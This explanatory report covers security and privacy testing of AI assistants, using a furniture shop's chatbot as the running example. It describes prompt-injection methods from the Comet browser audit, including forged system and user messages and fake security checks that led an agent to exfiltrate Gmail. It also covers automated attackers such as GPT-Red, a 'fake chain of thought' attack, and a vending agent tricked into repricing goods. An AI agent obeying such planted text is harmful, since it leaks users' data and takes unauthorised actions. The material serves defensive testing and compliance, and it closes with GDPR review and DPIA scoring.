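Testers need to understand how the service fits together before they attack it. Trail of Bits (2025) describes a threat modelling method called TRAIL, which starts with a list of all the components in scope. The testers draw a trust boundary wherever a security control restricts a connection between components, or ought to, and group components that share boundaries into trust zones. They then pair each connection with the people who might abuse it. In the shop, one pair is a stranger and the form for product reviews, which feeds the retrieval store. Each pair can suggest a threat scenario, a short account of how that person could exploit that connection. A lightweight review ends there, with general recommendations. In a comprehensive review, which costs more, the testers investigate the scenarios until they can write findings. A company with little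 money could buy the lightweight review and spend the rest on attacking the two or three worst scenarios.

Testers usually begin by trying ordinary web attacks on the interfaces and the login. They sign in as an invented customer and change the order number in a request to one belonging to another customer. They reuse expired sessions, guess passwords to see whether the site locks them out, and send messages straight to the API to check whether the chat window's filters apply there. They report a finding if one customer can get another's data, if a function works without the required login, or if a stranger can run up the shop's bill with unlimited requests. Such flaws occur in professional software. In 2022 Trail of Bits reviewed Linkerd, a system that manages traffic between the parts of an application, and found a dashboard without access controls. Anyone who found its network address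 could study the layout of the system behind it.

OWASP's procedure for testing the retrieval store starts without the model. Testers query the index directly with different users' credentials, compare the results with the access rules on the original documents, and report any mismatch. They also plant hostile documents by routes a real attacker could use, such as a review or a support ticket. Some of these are only loosely related to likely questions, because search software sometimes returns unexpected passages. Testers forge labels to see whether the service gives a stranger's text more weight when it is labelled as coming from the returns department. Finally, they try to turn the embeddings back into readable text, using a copy of the index such as a thief might take from a backup. If they recover a customer's letter, the shop has to protect the index as carefully as the letters.

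Testing the assistant's memory takes more than one conversation. A tester might attach a letter saying that this customer never has to return goods before getting a refund, sign out, and ask for a refund the next day. It is a finding if the assistant saved the claim as a fact and acts on it, or if one customer's note appears in another customer's session. The testers should read the stored notes as well as the replies, because a false note may have no visible effect until someone asks a relevant question.

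The testers try to make the service's tools do something that the signed-in user has no right to do. They call each function directly and alter its parameters, such as raising a refund from 40 euros to 400 or requesting a label for someone else's order. They also check whether a tool that fetches web pages will fetch private addresses inside the shop's network. If staff approve large refunds by hand, OWASP suggests testing the staff as well, to see whether urgent wording or a long run of harmless requests gets a bad one approved. An unauthorised action counts as a finding even if the model would normally have refused to request it. The most valuable test covers the layers together, by checking whether text planted in a document can lead to a tool call.

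Other programs, such as the customer's browser, also process the assistant's replies. Testers try to get the assistant to produce links, web code or the address of an external image. If the browser runs the code, an attacker may be able to act in the customer's account. If it loads the image automatically, the request can carry order details to the attacker's server. A strange reply that appears as plain text does not count as this kind of finding. OWASP considers looking for these later effects generally more effective than scanning the model's words.

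Suppliers are harder to test because the shop cannot authorise an attack on their systems. But testers can swap another version of the model or a tampered tool into the shop's own copy of the service. They can then check whether the filters still work and whether anyone gets a warning, and record a missing warning as a finding. In 2023, Trail of Bits raised a similar problem with Pacman, the program that installs software on the Arch Linux operating system. Someone who stole a developer's signing key could issue a malicious update under a new but valid signature, and users had no way to turn on a warning that the signature had changed.

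Testers can check the logs by keeping their own timed record of every attack and comparing the two. OWASP wants them to verify that the agent cannot suppress or alter entries while under attack. An attack missing from the logs is a finding, as is a password stored in readable form or a log that the wrong employee can open. When an attack succeeds but sets off an alert, OWASP lets the company consider the speed of its response when rating how serious the finding is, since an alert read days later does little about an email that has already been sent.

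Nobody can test all of this in ten days. OWASP asks the parties to agree in advance which layers the testers will cover, how deeply, and with how many hostile inputs, and to report whatever they leave out. In its words, "an untested ingestion path is a finding, not an assumption of safety". If the shop's testers run out of time before they try PDF attachments, the report lists that gap alongside the flaws they found, so readers don't mistake a short, cheap test for a thorough one. The shop can then pay for another two days or launch without attachments. The report also goes out of date, since *AI Pentesting*, by the testing company SecureLayer7, points out that a later change to the prompts, tools or settings can introduce a new risk.

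### The audit of Comet before its launch

Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, hired Trail of Bits to test its web browser, Comet, before launch. The audit took place in April 2025. The browser's sidebar assistant can read the page on the screen, search the user's browsing history, and click and type.

Trail of Bits used TRAIL to divide the product into two trust zones. One was the user's computer, which held browser profiles, browsing data and the cookies that keep a person signed in to websites. The other was Perplexity's servers, which ran the chat and agent sessions. The assistant's tools for fetching pages, controlling the browser and searching the browsing history moved data between the zones. The testers reasoned that an attacker who could influence those tools might be able to take private data from any website where the user was signed in.

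The attack scenario targets Gmail. A user who is signed in to Gmail opens a page that the attacker controls and asks the assistant to summarise it. The page includes text that the attacker wrote to give the assistant an apparent reason to open another address. In most versions of the attack, that address redirects to Gmail, which shows the inbox because the browser still holds the user's cookies. The assistant then copies the emails and submits them to the attacker's server as if this were part of preparing the summary.

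The testers built five working attacks from four families of technique.

- *Summarisation instructions* told the assistant how to summarise the page, and the steps included collecting material from elsewhere.
- *Fake security mechanisms* presented the copying of data as a safety check, such as a test for telling people from robots.
- *Fake system instructions* imitated the format of orders from the assistant's developer.
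- *Fake user requests* imitated a message from the person at the keyboard.

Three of the five attacks combined two families. One used two pages in sequence. The first page contained a forged user message that gave permission to share personal information with the attacker's site, and the second contained a request for the emails that relied on that permission.

Another attack worked only because the testers had made three typing errors in a forged system warning. The assistant obeyed the misspelled warning but identified it as fake once they corrected the spelling. This would have been hard to predict from a diagram, and a team that had tried only the correctly spelled version would have recorded a successful defence. OWASP advises testers to repeat each attack with altered wording and formatting to catch such cases.

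An ordinary check of access rights would have found nothing wrong at Gmail, because Gmail showed the inbox to a browser with a valid login. Browsers have long enforced the same-origin policy, which stops code from one website reading data from another. *Building Browser Agents* explains that an AI browser can get round this policy because the assistant moves between sites on the user's behalf. The leak depended on the page, the model, the browser and the cookies together, so the audit supports testing the whole service. But the audit also suggests that the comparison with ordinary software is too simple, because the testers needed to know how to mislead a language model as well as how websites handle logins.

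Trail of Bits published neither success rates nor the number of failed attempts, so the audit shows that the attacks were possible but gives little evidence of how reliably they worked. The firm also sells this kind of work. But Kyle Polley, security lead at its client Perplexity, credits the audit with helping to "identify and close these gaps before launch" and says the threat model now informs the company's continuing tests. Outsiders, including Chaikin and Sahib in *Agentic Browser Security*, later reported further prompt injection flaws in Comet.

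The firm made five recommendations based on the audit. Developers should map trust boundaries and data flows before deployment. They should treat system instructions, user input and outside content as separate levels of trust, each with its own rules. They should regularly attack the system with a growing library of injection techniques, including multi-step attacks. They should give the agent only the permissions its main job requires, and check what it can actually reach. They should validate, clean and monitor the model's input as they would any other input from the internet.

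Separating trust levels is the hardest of these, because models cannot reliably keep the sources apart. Limiting permissions depends much less on the model, but it reduces the usefulness of some products more than others. The furniture shop can take away its assistant's power to email strangers and lose nothing. Perplexity's assistant would be of little use for booking a flight or answering an email if it could not open the sites where its user is signed in, so Perplexity has to accept more risk or ask the user to confirm more steps.

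## The case for internal, automated and public testing

A contracted test of the furniture shop's assistant lasts ten days, and the shop's engineers will keep changing its prompts, tools and filters after the testers leave. Some people would therefore put most of the effort into testing by the developer's own staff, helped by automated attacks that can run every time the software changes. Others would put it into letting anyone acting in good faith test the service, before release and for as long as people use it.

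Internal staff know how the service works, and they can attack an unreleased version without showing it to strangers. They can also give an automated attacker information that outsiders rarely get, such as the probability that the target model assigned to each word of its reply. Human testers alone are not enough, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), because their exercises take a long time to design and run and produce too few varied attacks to train a model on.

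### The automated loop

An automated attacker is usually a language model that writes attacks, sees what happens and tries again. A shop could use one to test whether a product review can make its assistant email an order history to a stranger.

1. The attacking model writes a review that contains a hidden instruction.
2. Test software adds the review to a copy of the retrieval store and asks the assistant about the table.
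3. A judge decides whether the attack worked. It can be a simple program that checks the dummy mailbox for an order history, or another language model that reads the conversation.
4. The attacking model receives the verdict and the assistant's reply, and rewrites the review.
5. The loop repeats until an attack works or the budget runs out.

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) compared an attacker that could revise its prompts with one that made the same number of independent attempts. The attacker that revised its prompts succeeded more often, especially when both had many attempts.

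Engineers can run automated attacks as part of each build, so they learn quickly if a change to the system instructions has brought back a vulnerability they had already fixed. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) suggests Promptfoo for this, an open-source tool now owned by OpenAI. Automated attacks need permission, as manual ones do. OpenAI's *Red teaming* tells customers of its managed testing service to submit only what they own or have express authority to test.

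A simpler kind of tool is the scanner, which sends a model many prepared attacks and looks for signs of failure in the replies. One of the best known is garak, a free tool developed by the chip maker NVIDIA. Its design paper, *garak* (2024), compares it to Nmap, a program that finds machines on a network by sending them data and analysing the replies. In garak, a "generator" is the system under test, "probes" send it hostile prompts, "detectors" look for failures in its answers, and "buffs" alter the prompts, for example by rewording them. *Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026) shows developers how to run a first scan on hardware they already own.

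Such a scan would be a cheap start for the shop, but it finds only failures for which somebody has written a probe and a detector. The standard probes don't test the shop's discount rule, so a scan could miss the 40-euro sofa. It would also miss the mail program's lack of an address check, because that flaw doesn't appear in the model's replies. Real attackers adapt when a defence stops them, as participants could in Microsoft's public contest *LLMail-Inject* (2025), where 839 people sent 208,095 attacks to a simulated email assistant. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues point out in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) that adaptive attacks have easily beaten defences that scored perfectly on fixed tests.

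### GPT-Red

OpenAI announced GPT-Red, an attacking model for internal use, on July 15, 2026. The company trained it through self-play, in which an attacker and several defender models improve by competing with each other. The training used reinforcement learning, which scores each of a model's attempts and adjusts the model to score higher.

Wallace and colleagues started from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. In each round, the training software picks an ordinary task, such as answering a question from someone's email, and a defender to carry it out. It gives GPT-Red a goal, such as leaking a password, and one place to write, such as the body of a single email. GPT-Red tries drafts on the defender, sees the results and submits a final version. Automatic checks score an attack zero if it breaks the rules, for example by changing something a real attacker could not reach. If the attack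 is valid, the defender reads it and carries on with the task. GPT-Red scores if the attack achieves its goal. The defender scores only if it resists the attack and still completes the user's task, so it can't win by refusing to do anything.

The training used roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent commercial models. Wallace and colleagues describe it as the largest published safety training run.

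OpenAI compared GPT-Red with people by rebuilding the scenarios from a public contest that Gray Swan held in late 2025. GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, while the human contestants succeeded in 13%. The conditions were unequal because GPT-Red could concentrate on one model, whereas the contestants spread their efforts over 13. The result is still strong evidence that GPT-Red writes better injections than most contestants. But the organisers had chosen the goal and the place for the hidden text in every scenario, so the result doesn't measure who is better at finding weak points in a service.

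OpenAI also let GPT-Red attack an AI agent that runs a real vending machine business in its office. The agent sets prices, orders stock and talks to customers in a chat program. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red sent the live agent a message with forged data that made it appear to come from an administrator. GPT-Red got the agent to reprice an expensive item at 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 to sell at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. The furniture shop's assistant has similar powers, so this is probably the most relevant test for a company like the shop.

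GPT-Red's main purpose is to make other models harder to attack. An early version produced the "fake chain of thought" attack, which plants text that imitates the target's reasoning so that the target treats the attacker's plan as its own. Such attacks worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, and they work on GPT-5.6 Sol less than 10% of the time.

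OpenAI reports that when GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 Sol with direct injections, one attack in 2,000 (0.05%) succeeded. This is the lowest of the available figures because the model had trained against the same attacker. In the rebuilt contest scenarios, which use indirect injections, slightly under 4% of GPT-Red's attempts succeeded, although OpenAI had left out the protections that surround the model in a real product. Gray Swan estimated a 27% chance of at least one successful attack on the same model in 15 attempts, or about 2% per attempt. A shop whose assistant reads thousands of reviews should plan for the higher figures.

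OpenAI does not offer GPT-Red outside the company because it wants to keep the skills it trained into the model away from attackers. The decision is reasonable, but it means outsiders can't repeat the tests. The furniture shop can't use GPT-Red either. The shop benefits only if it rents a model that OpenAI trained with GPT-Red, and even then GPT-Red has never attacked the shop's own index or mail program.

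### Wrong verdicts and familiar attacks

Critics of automated testing say that the automated judges make mistakes and the automated attackers keep reusing methods that have worked before. OpenAI's own research supports both criticisms.

In one training exercise, the target's instructions prohibited emojis, symbols and pictograms. The attacking model asked for a reply in Chinese, and the automatic grader counted the Chinese characters as a violation. Wallace and colleagues write that their attackers commonly exploit such ambiguities. When the researchers replayed attacks from the 2025 contest against GPT-5.6, the grader reported one success, but a person who read the conversation found that the attack had failed.

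Small error rates become a serious problem when successful attacks are rare. Suppose the shop runs 10,000 attacks on a new version, 10 of them work, and the judge misclassifies 1% of the conversations. It will report about 100 failed attacks as successes, so roughly nine in ten of its alarms will be false. A member of staff can read the 110 or so flagged conversations and discard the false alarms. Missed successes are more dangerous, because nobody reads the thousands of conversations the judge has passed, and a random sample of 200 will probably not include a missed success.

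Defenders of automation reply that many tests don't need a language model as judge. A script can check whether the dummy mailbox contains the order history, for example. Such checks work well for leaks and unauthorised actions, but less well for questions of judgement, such as whether the assistant misled a customer about her right to a refund.

OpenAI had already conceded the complaint about repetition in 2024. In early runs of the GPT-Red project, an attacker trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks, so the researchers used many defenders with different strengths. In a trial with nine defenders, attacks that beat one did not always work on the others, which suggests that the attacker had adapted to each. The fake chain of thought was also new to OpenAI when the model found it, although another research group discovered it at about the same time.

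This answers much of the complaint about wording, but GPT-Red still works within a threat model that people wrote. In its main training on indirect injection, it could change only one tool's response or a few unimportant files. It has trained less on images, jailbreaks and attacks that build up over several messages, like the one that won the 40-euro sofa. Wallace and colleagues accept that people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would not.

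### Bug bounties and safe harbour

People outside the company bring their own ideas of what could go wrong. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) argues that independent researchers find jailbreaks, biased answers and privacy leaks that internal teams miss. Some outside testers are people a recruiter might never have considered. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the top performer in Gray Swan's original arena was a lawyer from Melbourne.

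A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay anyone who reports a valid flaw under published rules. The shop might offer 500 euros to anyone who can make the assistant reveal another customer's order, provided they use only test accounts and stop at the first success. The reporter sends the steps and evidence to staff, who reproduce the flaw, rate its severity, pay the reporter and fix it. The shop and the reporter also agree on when the reporter may publish.

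Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all accept flaw reports in this way, but each decides what counts. Google defines four kinds of prompt attack and accepts three in its reward programme, sending reports of harmful content elsewhere. Bugcrowd, a company that runs bounties for others, wants AI developers to pay for reports of safety and trustworthiness flaws as well as security holes. Bugcrowd would gain business from this, but the wider scope is useful for cases like the sofa discount, where the customer didn't break into anything.

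Researchers also need legal protection. Someone who tries to open another customer's order may be breaking the law or the shop's terms, even if she intends to report what she finds. A safe harbour is a commitment not to take action against people who test in good faith and follow the rules. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) presents a proposal from 34 authors that combines safe harbour with standard reports and a shared system for passing them on. The shop's promise would not bind its model supplier or a public prosecutor, so a careful researcher would still want to know whose systems she is testing.

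### FLARE-AI

A hidden instruction that fools the shop's assistant may also fool every other assistant built on the same model. The researcher who finds it would have to tell the shop, the model's developer and perhaps a dozen other companies. Zhu and colleagues estimate that filling in a form for each company could take a day or more. Many people instead report the flaw to only one company or post it on social media.

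FLARE-AI, a free reporting form released on July 1, 2026, is meant to solve this. Longpre and colleagues first compared 12 existing systems. Three let people report anonymously, and nine allowed public disclosure. The forms ranged from seven fields, in one of OpenAI's, to 53, in one from MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. Long forms help the recipient reproduce a flaw but discourage people from reporting it. The team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, and some security researchers tried early versions of FLARE-AI by reporting real flaws they had found.

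The form first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it on purpose, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The first two answers determine which later questions appear. If the flaw involves child sexual abuse material, the site does not accept the report and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because merely possessing such material can be a crime. Only six fields are compulsory, and the reporter can fill in up to 30.

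The software then produces a report that other programs can read and suggests who should receive it. A report about the shop's assistant could go to the model's developer, a database of AI incidents and CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates fixes for software flaws. CERT/CC specialists review the report and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with all affected companies, according to the university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*.

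At its launch, FLARE-AI was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. Its creators have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. The comparison of the 12 systems is good evidence that the problem exists, and the new form is a plausible remedy.

### Public exercises and prize contests

Governments and non-profits can also invite the public to take part in time-limited tests. Kennedy and colleagues describe three such exercises from late 2024, which the non-profit Humane Intelligence ran with public bodies. The first was part of a NIST pilot. Any adult living in the United States could apply, and 457 people enrolled. In September and October, they tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice about food, a travel adviser invent facts, and a film guide reveal spoilers.

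The 30 highest scorers went on to a three-day event at a security conference. They worked in two teams and looked for six categories of risk in office software that four companies had submitted. The third exercise, with a Singapore government agency, looked for cultural bias across nine countries and languages. Kennedy and colleagues give few numerical results, so the pilots mainly show that such events are feasible. They also suggest that public exercises could help small companies that can't afford a red team, such as the furniture shop.

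Prize contests have produced more data. Gray Swan (2025) recorded 1.8 million attempts and 62,000 successes against 22 models in a month-long contest with the UK AI Security Institute. The late-2025 contest that OpenAI later rebuilt was harder because a winning attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful without revealing it in the reply to the user. A program checked the agent's actions in most scenarios, and a language model scored how well the reply hid them. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

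Every model in the contest failed at least sometimes. The number of successful attacks rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, and contestants were still finding flaws when the contest ended. However, the success rates overstate the danger from any single real attack, because participants could read the conversation in advance and knew which action they had to trigger.

Gray Swan relaunched its arena on October 20, 2026 with a contest called Indirect Prompt Injection Black. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsor the contest, which offers $300,000 in prizes. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from Reflection AI, describes it as a three-week bounty on the agent software that companies use, which makes it more realistic than a test of a bare model. New scenarios appeared each week until November 2. Contestants attack in sandboxes (sealed test environments), and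 a person must supervise every agent. Gray Swan bars anyone who ignores an agent that misbehaves. Kahn's article contains no results because the contest was still running at the time.

Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that attacking agents takes much more technical skill than fooling the chatbots of 2024 did, and that fewer people are now able and willing to do it. The new arena includes training for beginners. Public testing is therefore open to everyone in principle but increasingly relies on specialists.

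### Late reports and exposed users

The main objection to public testing is that it often begins when customers are already using the service. If a stranger finds the shop's missing address check a month after launch, a thief may have found it three weeks earlier. Publishing a flaw before it is fixed increases that risk, and Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central collection of reports would be valuable to criminals.

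Organisers can limit who sees reports. FLARE-AI does not store them centrally, and the reporter chooses who gets a copy. After the 2025 contest, Gray Swan gave each AI company the attacks on its own models and gave the full set to the British and American government institutes. It published only 95 attacks, all against an openly available model, after checking that none worked on the closed models.

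Public testing can also start before release. Gray Swan runs private arenas where vetted people who have signed non-disclosure agreements attack AI companies' models, including some without safeguards. The shop could invite a few dozen bounty hunters to attack a copy of its service containing invented customer records.

Supporters add that testing has to continue after launch, whatever testing came before it. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company used an automated attacker to find and repair flaws in its Atlas browser agent after release. This is a good argument for a bounty, but it doesn't justify leaving the first serious test to the public, because a later repair doesn't help customers whose addresses have already leaked.

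### What a contract adds

A bounty pays only for successful attacks, so if the shop receives no reports about the retrieval index, it can't easily tell whether attacks failed or nobody tried. Dziemian and colleagues found that effort in their contest varied between models and scenarios, and that a few skilled people contributed disproportionately. Contracted testers can agree to examine the index, the memory and the mail program, and the shop pays them even if they find nothing. They can then report which attacks failed and which parts they did not test.

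A contract also lets the shop give its code, logs and design documents to people who did not build the service. Its own engineers have the same access, but they may assume that the mail program checks addresses. Members of the public might question that assumption, but they can't read the code. A contracted tester can question the assumption and read the code before the first customer arrives, and can change direction when something looks odd, for instance by tracing a strange reply through the search software to the access rules.

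OpenAI says it will keep using human and third-party testers alongside GPT-Red. It would make sense for the shop to run the automated attacks first, so that it doesn't pay specialists to rediscover known weaknesses. The testers can then spend their ten days on the parts the scanner can't reach and return to check the repairs. They can also leave scripts of their successful attacks for the shop to run on every later version.

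## Privacy review as an examination of data flows and legal duties

The furniture shop could break the law even if its assistant withstood every attack. For example, the shop might keep all conversations indefinitely and let a contractor abroad read them to rate the replies. Someone at the shop may have made these decisions without noticing, but a correct map of where the data goes would show both.

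Many privacy reviewers start with such a map because they believe that most privacy failures are decisions about data. *AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations* (Barberá, 2025) gives this view some support. It lists 11 privacy risks in systems built on language models, and only the first, weak protection that leads to a breach, is mainly a security problem. Most of the others are choices, such as keeping data too long or using it for a new purpose. The list doesn't show how often each risk occurs, but a reviewer who looked only for break-ins would miss most of the risks listed.

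### Seven questions

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a controller is an organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor is a company that handles the data on the controller's behalf. The shop is the controller of its customers' messages. The model supplier is normally a processor, provided it uses the messages only as the shop instructs.

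The reviewer can ask the same seven questions wherever the service stores data or passes it on.

| Question | What the reviewer wants to know | An answer that isn't good enough |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the shop uses the data for at this stage | "To improve our services" |
| Legal basis | Which of the GDPR's six grounds allows this use | "The customer typed it in" |
| Necessity | Whether the shop could do the job with less | "The model might need it" |
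| Access | Which people and programs can read it | "Only authorised staff" |
| Retention | When the shop deletes it, and what triggers the deletion | "As long as necessary" |
| Transfer abroad | Which countries it reaches, including through remote access | "Our supplier has an office in Dublin" |
| People's rights | How a customer can see, correct or erase it, or object to its use | "They can write to us" |

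### One message from collection to deletion

**Collection.** A customer writes that she is returning a table late because she was in hospital, and attaches a letter from the clinic. The shop has now collected health data, for which the GDPR requires both an ordinary legal basis and a special exception, such as her explicit consent. The shop doesn't need her diagnosis to process the return. Barberá recommends warning people before they share such details and flagging sensitive text before the service processes or logs it. The reviewer asks to see the warning, the filter's settings and a recording of the browser's network traffic, which can show whether an analytics script on the page is sending her words to another company.

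**Prompt assembly.** The shop's software adds the customer's name, address, last 20 orders and a note that she complained in March to the prompt. She asked about one order, so the reviewer questions whether the other 19 are necessary. A design document may show only a template with a blank marked "customer data", so the reviewer should ask for the complete prompts from a dozen test conversations and have someone justify each field.

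**Retrieval.** The search software adds passages from the returns policy and perhaps from earlier letters. Barberá advises limiting retrieval to approved, privacy-screened sources and warns that an outside search service may record the queries. The reviewer needs the list of sources, the index's access rules and the passages retrieved for the test questions. If somebody indexed the letters as part of a whole folder, the shop has probably never considered whether it needs them there.

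**Model supplier.** The prompt now leaves the shop. The contract may limit storage to 30 days while the default setting on the shop's account still allows longer. The reviewer compares the signed contract with an export of the settings and checks which regional server receives the requests. The reviewer also asks for the list of sub-processors, the companies the supplier itself relies on. If data leaves the EU for a country whose protection the EU has not recognised as adequate, the shop normally needs another safeguard, such as standard contractual clauses. Evidence is hard to get at this stage. Barberá notes that users of a closed model depend on the provider's safeguards and can't easily verify them.

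**Output.** The reply goes to the customer, and a tool call may send her address to the email company. If the assistant puts her hospital stay in the subject line, that company also receives health data. The reviewer reads the messages and tool call records from the test conversations. If the assistant can refuse refunds, the reviewer also asks how the customer can reach a person. The GDPR restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing a refund on a table probably doesn't have such an effect, though refusing a loan would.

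One message can leave copies in the chat log, the tool log, an error report and an outside monitoring service. Barberá warns that logs can add up to a dataset that reveals patterns about individuals. To check retention, the reviewer can ask for the date of the oldest entry in each log. If the policy sets a 30-day limit and the oldest entry is 14 months old, nobody is enforcing the limit. To check access, the reviewer compares the accounts that can open the logs with the record of who has opened them.

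When a customer clicks "thumbs down", the software may put the conversation in a queue for someone to read. The privacy reviewer asks who employs the readers, where they work and whether the customer knew that a person might read the conversation. The evidence includes the contractor's agreement, the access log of the reading tool and a sample from the queue, which will show whether the software removes names.

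**Reuse for training.** The shop collected two years of chats to help customers and then used them to train a model. It would probably rely on legitimate interest, a legal basis that doesn't require consent but has three conditions. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) explains how they apply to AI. (The EDPB is the European Data Protection Board, through which the EU's privacy regulators agree on common guidance.)

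- The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. The board gives developing a conversational agent to assist users as a possible example, so the shop should manage this.
- The processing must be necessary, with no less intrusive way to achieve the purpose. The shop has to explain why it couldn't use invented chats, or real ones without names and numbers.
- The customers' interests and rights must not override the shop's interest. The board considers what people could reasonably expect, and someone who complained about a wobbly chair two years ago had little reason to expect that the complaint would train a model.

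Here the reviewer should inspect the training file itself and the program that filtered it. The reviewer should also check the privacy notice that applied when the customers wrote, and look for proof that the shop left out anyone who had objected.

Barberá warns that data may persist in logs, backups and other companies' systems after a deletion request, and recommends regular audits. A reviewer can test this by requesting deletion of an invented customer's data and checking whether any remains.

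1. Give the customer a phone number and a phrase that appear nowhere else, and send both through the assistant in a message and an attached letter.
2. Search every store for them and compare the results with the map. A copy in a place that the map omits is a finding.
3. Ask for erasure by the route that real customers use.
4. Search again once the shop reports that it has finished. The GDPR generally allows it one month to respond.
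5. Restore a backup on an isolated machine and check whether the shop's procedure removes the customer again.
6. Ask the model supplier and the email company to confirm in writing what they deleted and when.

### The data protection impact assessment

The GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before any processing that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. Article 35 names three cases: systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, large-scale use of health data or other specially protected data, and large-scale monitoring of public places. National regulators publish longer lists. Barberá lists new technology and children's data among the common triggers, and considers a DPIA prudent even when the law doesn't require one. The shop should do one because its assistant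 is new, has many users and may receive letters about illnesses.

A DPIA must describe the processing and its purposes, assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people, and set out measures to address those risks. The risks that count are those to customers, not risks to the shop such as a fine or bad publicity. The shop must also consult its data protection officer, if it has one, and seek the views of the people affected where appropriate.

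Companies can choose their own format for a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), as the law firm Hayes Solicitors explains in *EDPB Publish Template DPIA*. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) released a draft template in April 2026 and took comments until June 9. The EDPB's *Template for Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2026) has headings for sub-processors, secondary uses and supporting assets. A shop that has already mapped a message's path through its service can use that map to fill in much of this.

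Under Article 36, the shop must also consult its regulator before it starts the processing if the DPIA shows that the risk would remain high despite the measures the shop can take. If the regulator thinks the plan would break the law, it has up to eight weeks to give written advice, and it can take six more in complex cases. It can pause these periods while it waits for information, and it can also ban the processing. The shop's penetration test was due to end four weeks before launch, so a DPIA that began then would leave too little time for a consultation.

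### Scoring the risks of a customer chatbot

Whether a risk is "high" depends on how somebody scores it, and Barberá's report, *AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations Large Language Models (LLMs)*, offers a method. Barberá intends it to support a DPIA, not to replace one. The board says that it commissioned the report at the request of Croatia's regulator and that the report doesn't necessarily reflect the board's official position.

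In the main worked example, which resembles the furniture shop, a company that sells kitchen equipment is designing a chatbot that recognises customers and looks up their records. The chatbot runs on a ready-made model with extra training. The company brings together engineers, specialists in security, privacy and design, and ideally some customers. They draw the data flow, ask what could go wrong, and select eight of the 11 risks.

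They then estimate each risk's probability by rating seven criteria from 1 to 4:

- how often people use the system
- how sensitive the setting is
- whether similar systems have failed
- outside conditions, such as gaps in regulation
- how robust the system is
- the quality of the data
- the skill of the people overseeing it

The probability score is the mean of the seven ratings. For a data breach, the calculation is

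(3 + 1 + 3 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 7 = 15 / 7 ≈ 2.14,

which falls in the "low" band, from 1.6 to 2.5.

The team rates severity on 11 criteria. The mean for the breach is 25 / 11 ≈ 2.27, which would make its severity "limited". But seven of the criteria can override the mean, including the sensitivity of the data, the number of people affected and whether the harm is reversible. The highest rating among those seven becomes the final score. The breach is rated 3 on two of them, so its severity is "significant". The team then looks up the combined risk in this matrix.

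| Severity | Risk if unlikely | Risk at low probability | Risk at high probability | Risk at very high probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very limited | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| Limited | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Significant | Medium | High | Very high | Very high |
| Very significant | Very high | Very high | Very high | Very high |

All eight risks have low probability and significant severity, so all are rated high. The company decides to reduce them with measures that include encryption, collecting fewer details, searching only approved records, deleting data on schedule and auditing deletion requests. These lower the severity to "limited" and the risk to medium, which Barberá calls "not yet acceptable". The company can add measures, improve its monitoring or share the risk through insurance. It can also reconsider how much risk it will tolerate and record its reasons.

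The scores are fictitious, so the example shows how to do the calculation but not how risky such chatbots are. It also reveals some weaknesses in the method. The company can't tell from eight identical results what to fix first. The results are identical because every risk has a 3 on one criterion, which is enough to make every severity "significant". That criterion concerns the fundamental right at stake and how well the processing fits the lawful limits on it. The measures would have to lower this rating to bring the severity down to "limited", and encryption alone probably can't. Barberá gives no new ratings to show how the severity fell.

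Averaging can also hide serious problems. A system rated 4, the worst rating, for both robustness and data quality and 1 for the other five criteria would average 13 / 7 ≈ 1.86, which still counts as low probability. Barberá allows teams to give some criteria more weight, and a careful reviewer would do so here.

The severity scale is more informative for the furniture shop. Health data gets a 4, which makes the severity "very significant" and the risk "very high" at every level of probability. If the shop applies the method literally, making a leak less likely won't lower the risk rating, so it has to change what data it holds. For example, it could refuse medical letters in the chat and ask customers to show them to an employee who keeps no copy.

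The scores can also have legal consequences, because the company must consult the regulator if a risk stays high, but not if it is medium. The people doing the scoring may also be the ones who want to launch, so it makes sense to have an outside reviewer repeat the scoring. The kitchen company also sets some limits in advance. For instance, attempts to determine whether someone's record was in the training data must succeed less than 1% of the time, and outside auditors must confirm this where the data is sensitive.

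### When a model counts as anonymous

A model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous, so the GDPR may still apply to the shop's model even if the shop argues that it contains only numbers. The EDPB took this position in Opinion 28/2024, after Ireland's regulator raised the question in September 2024, and said that regulators should judge each case.

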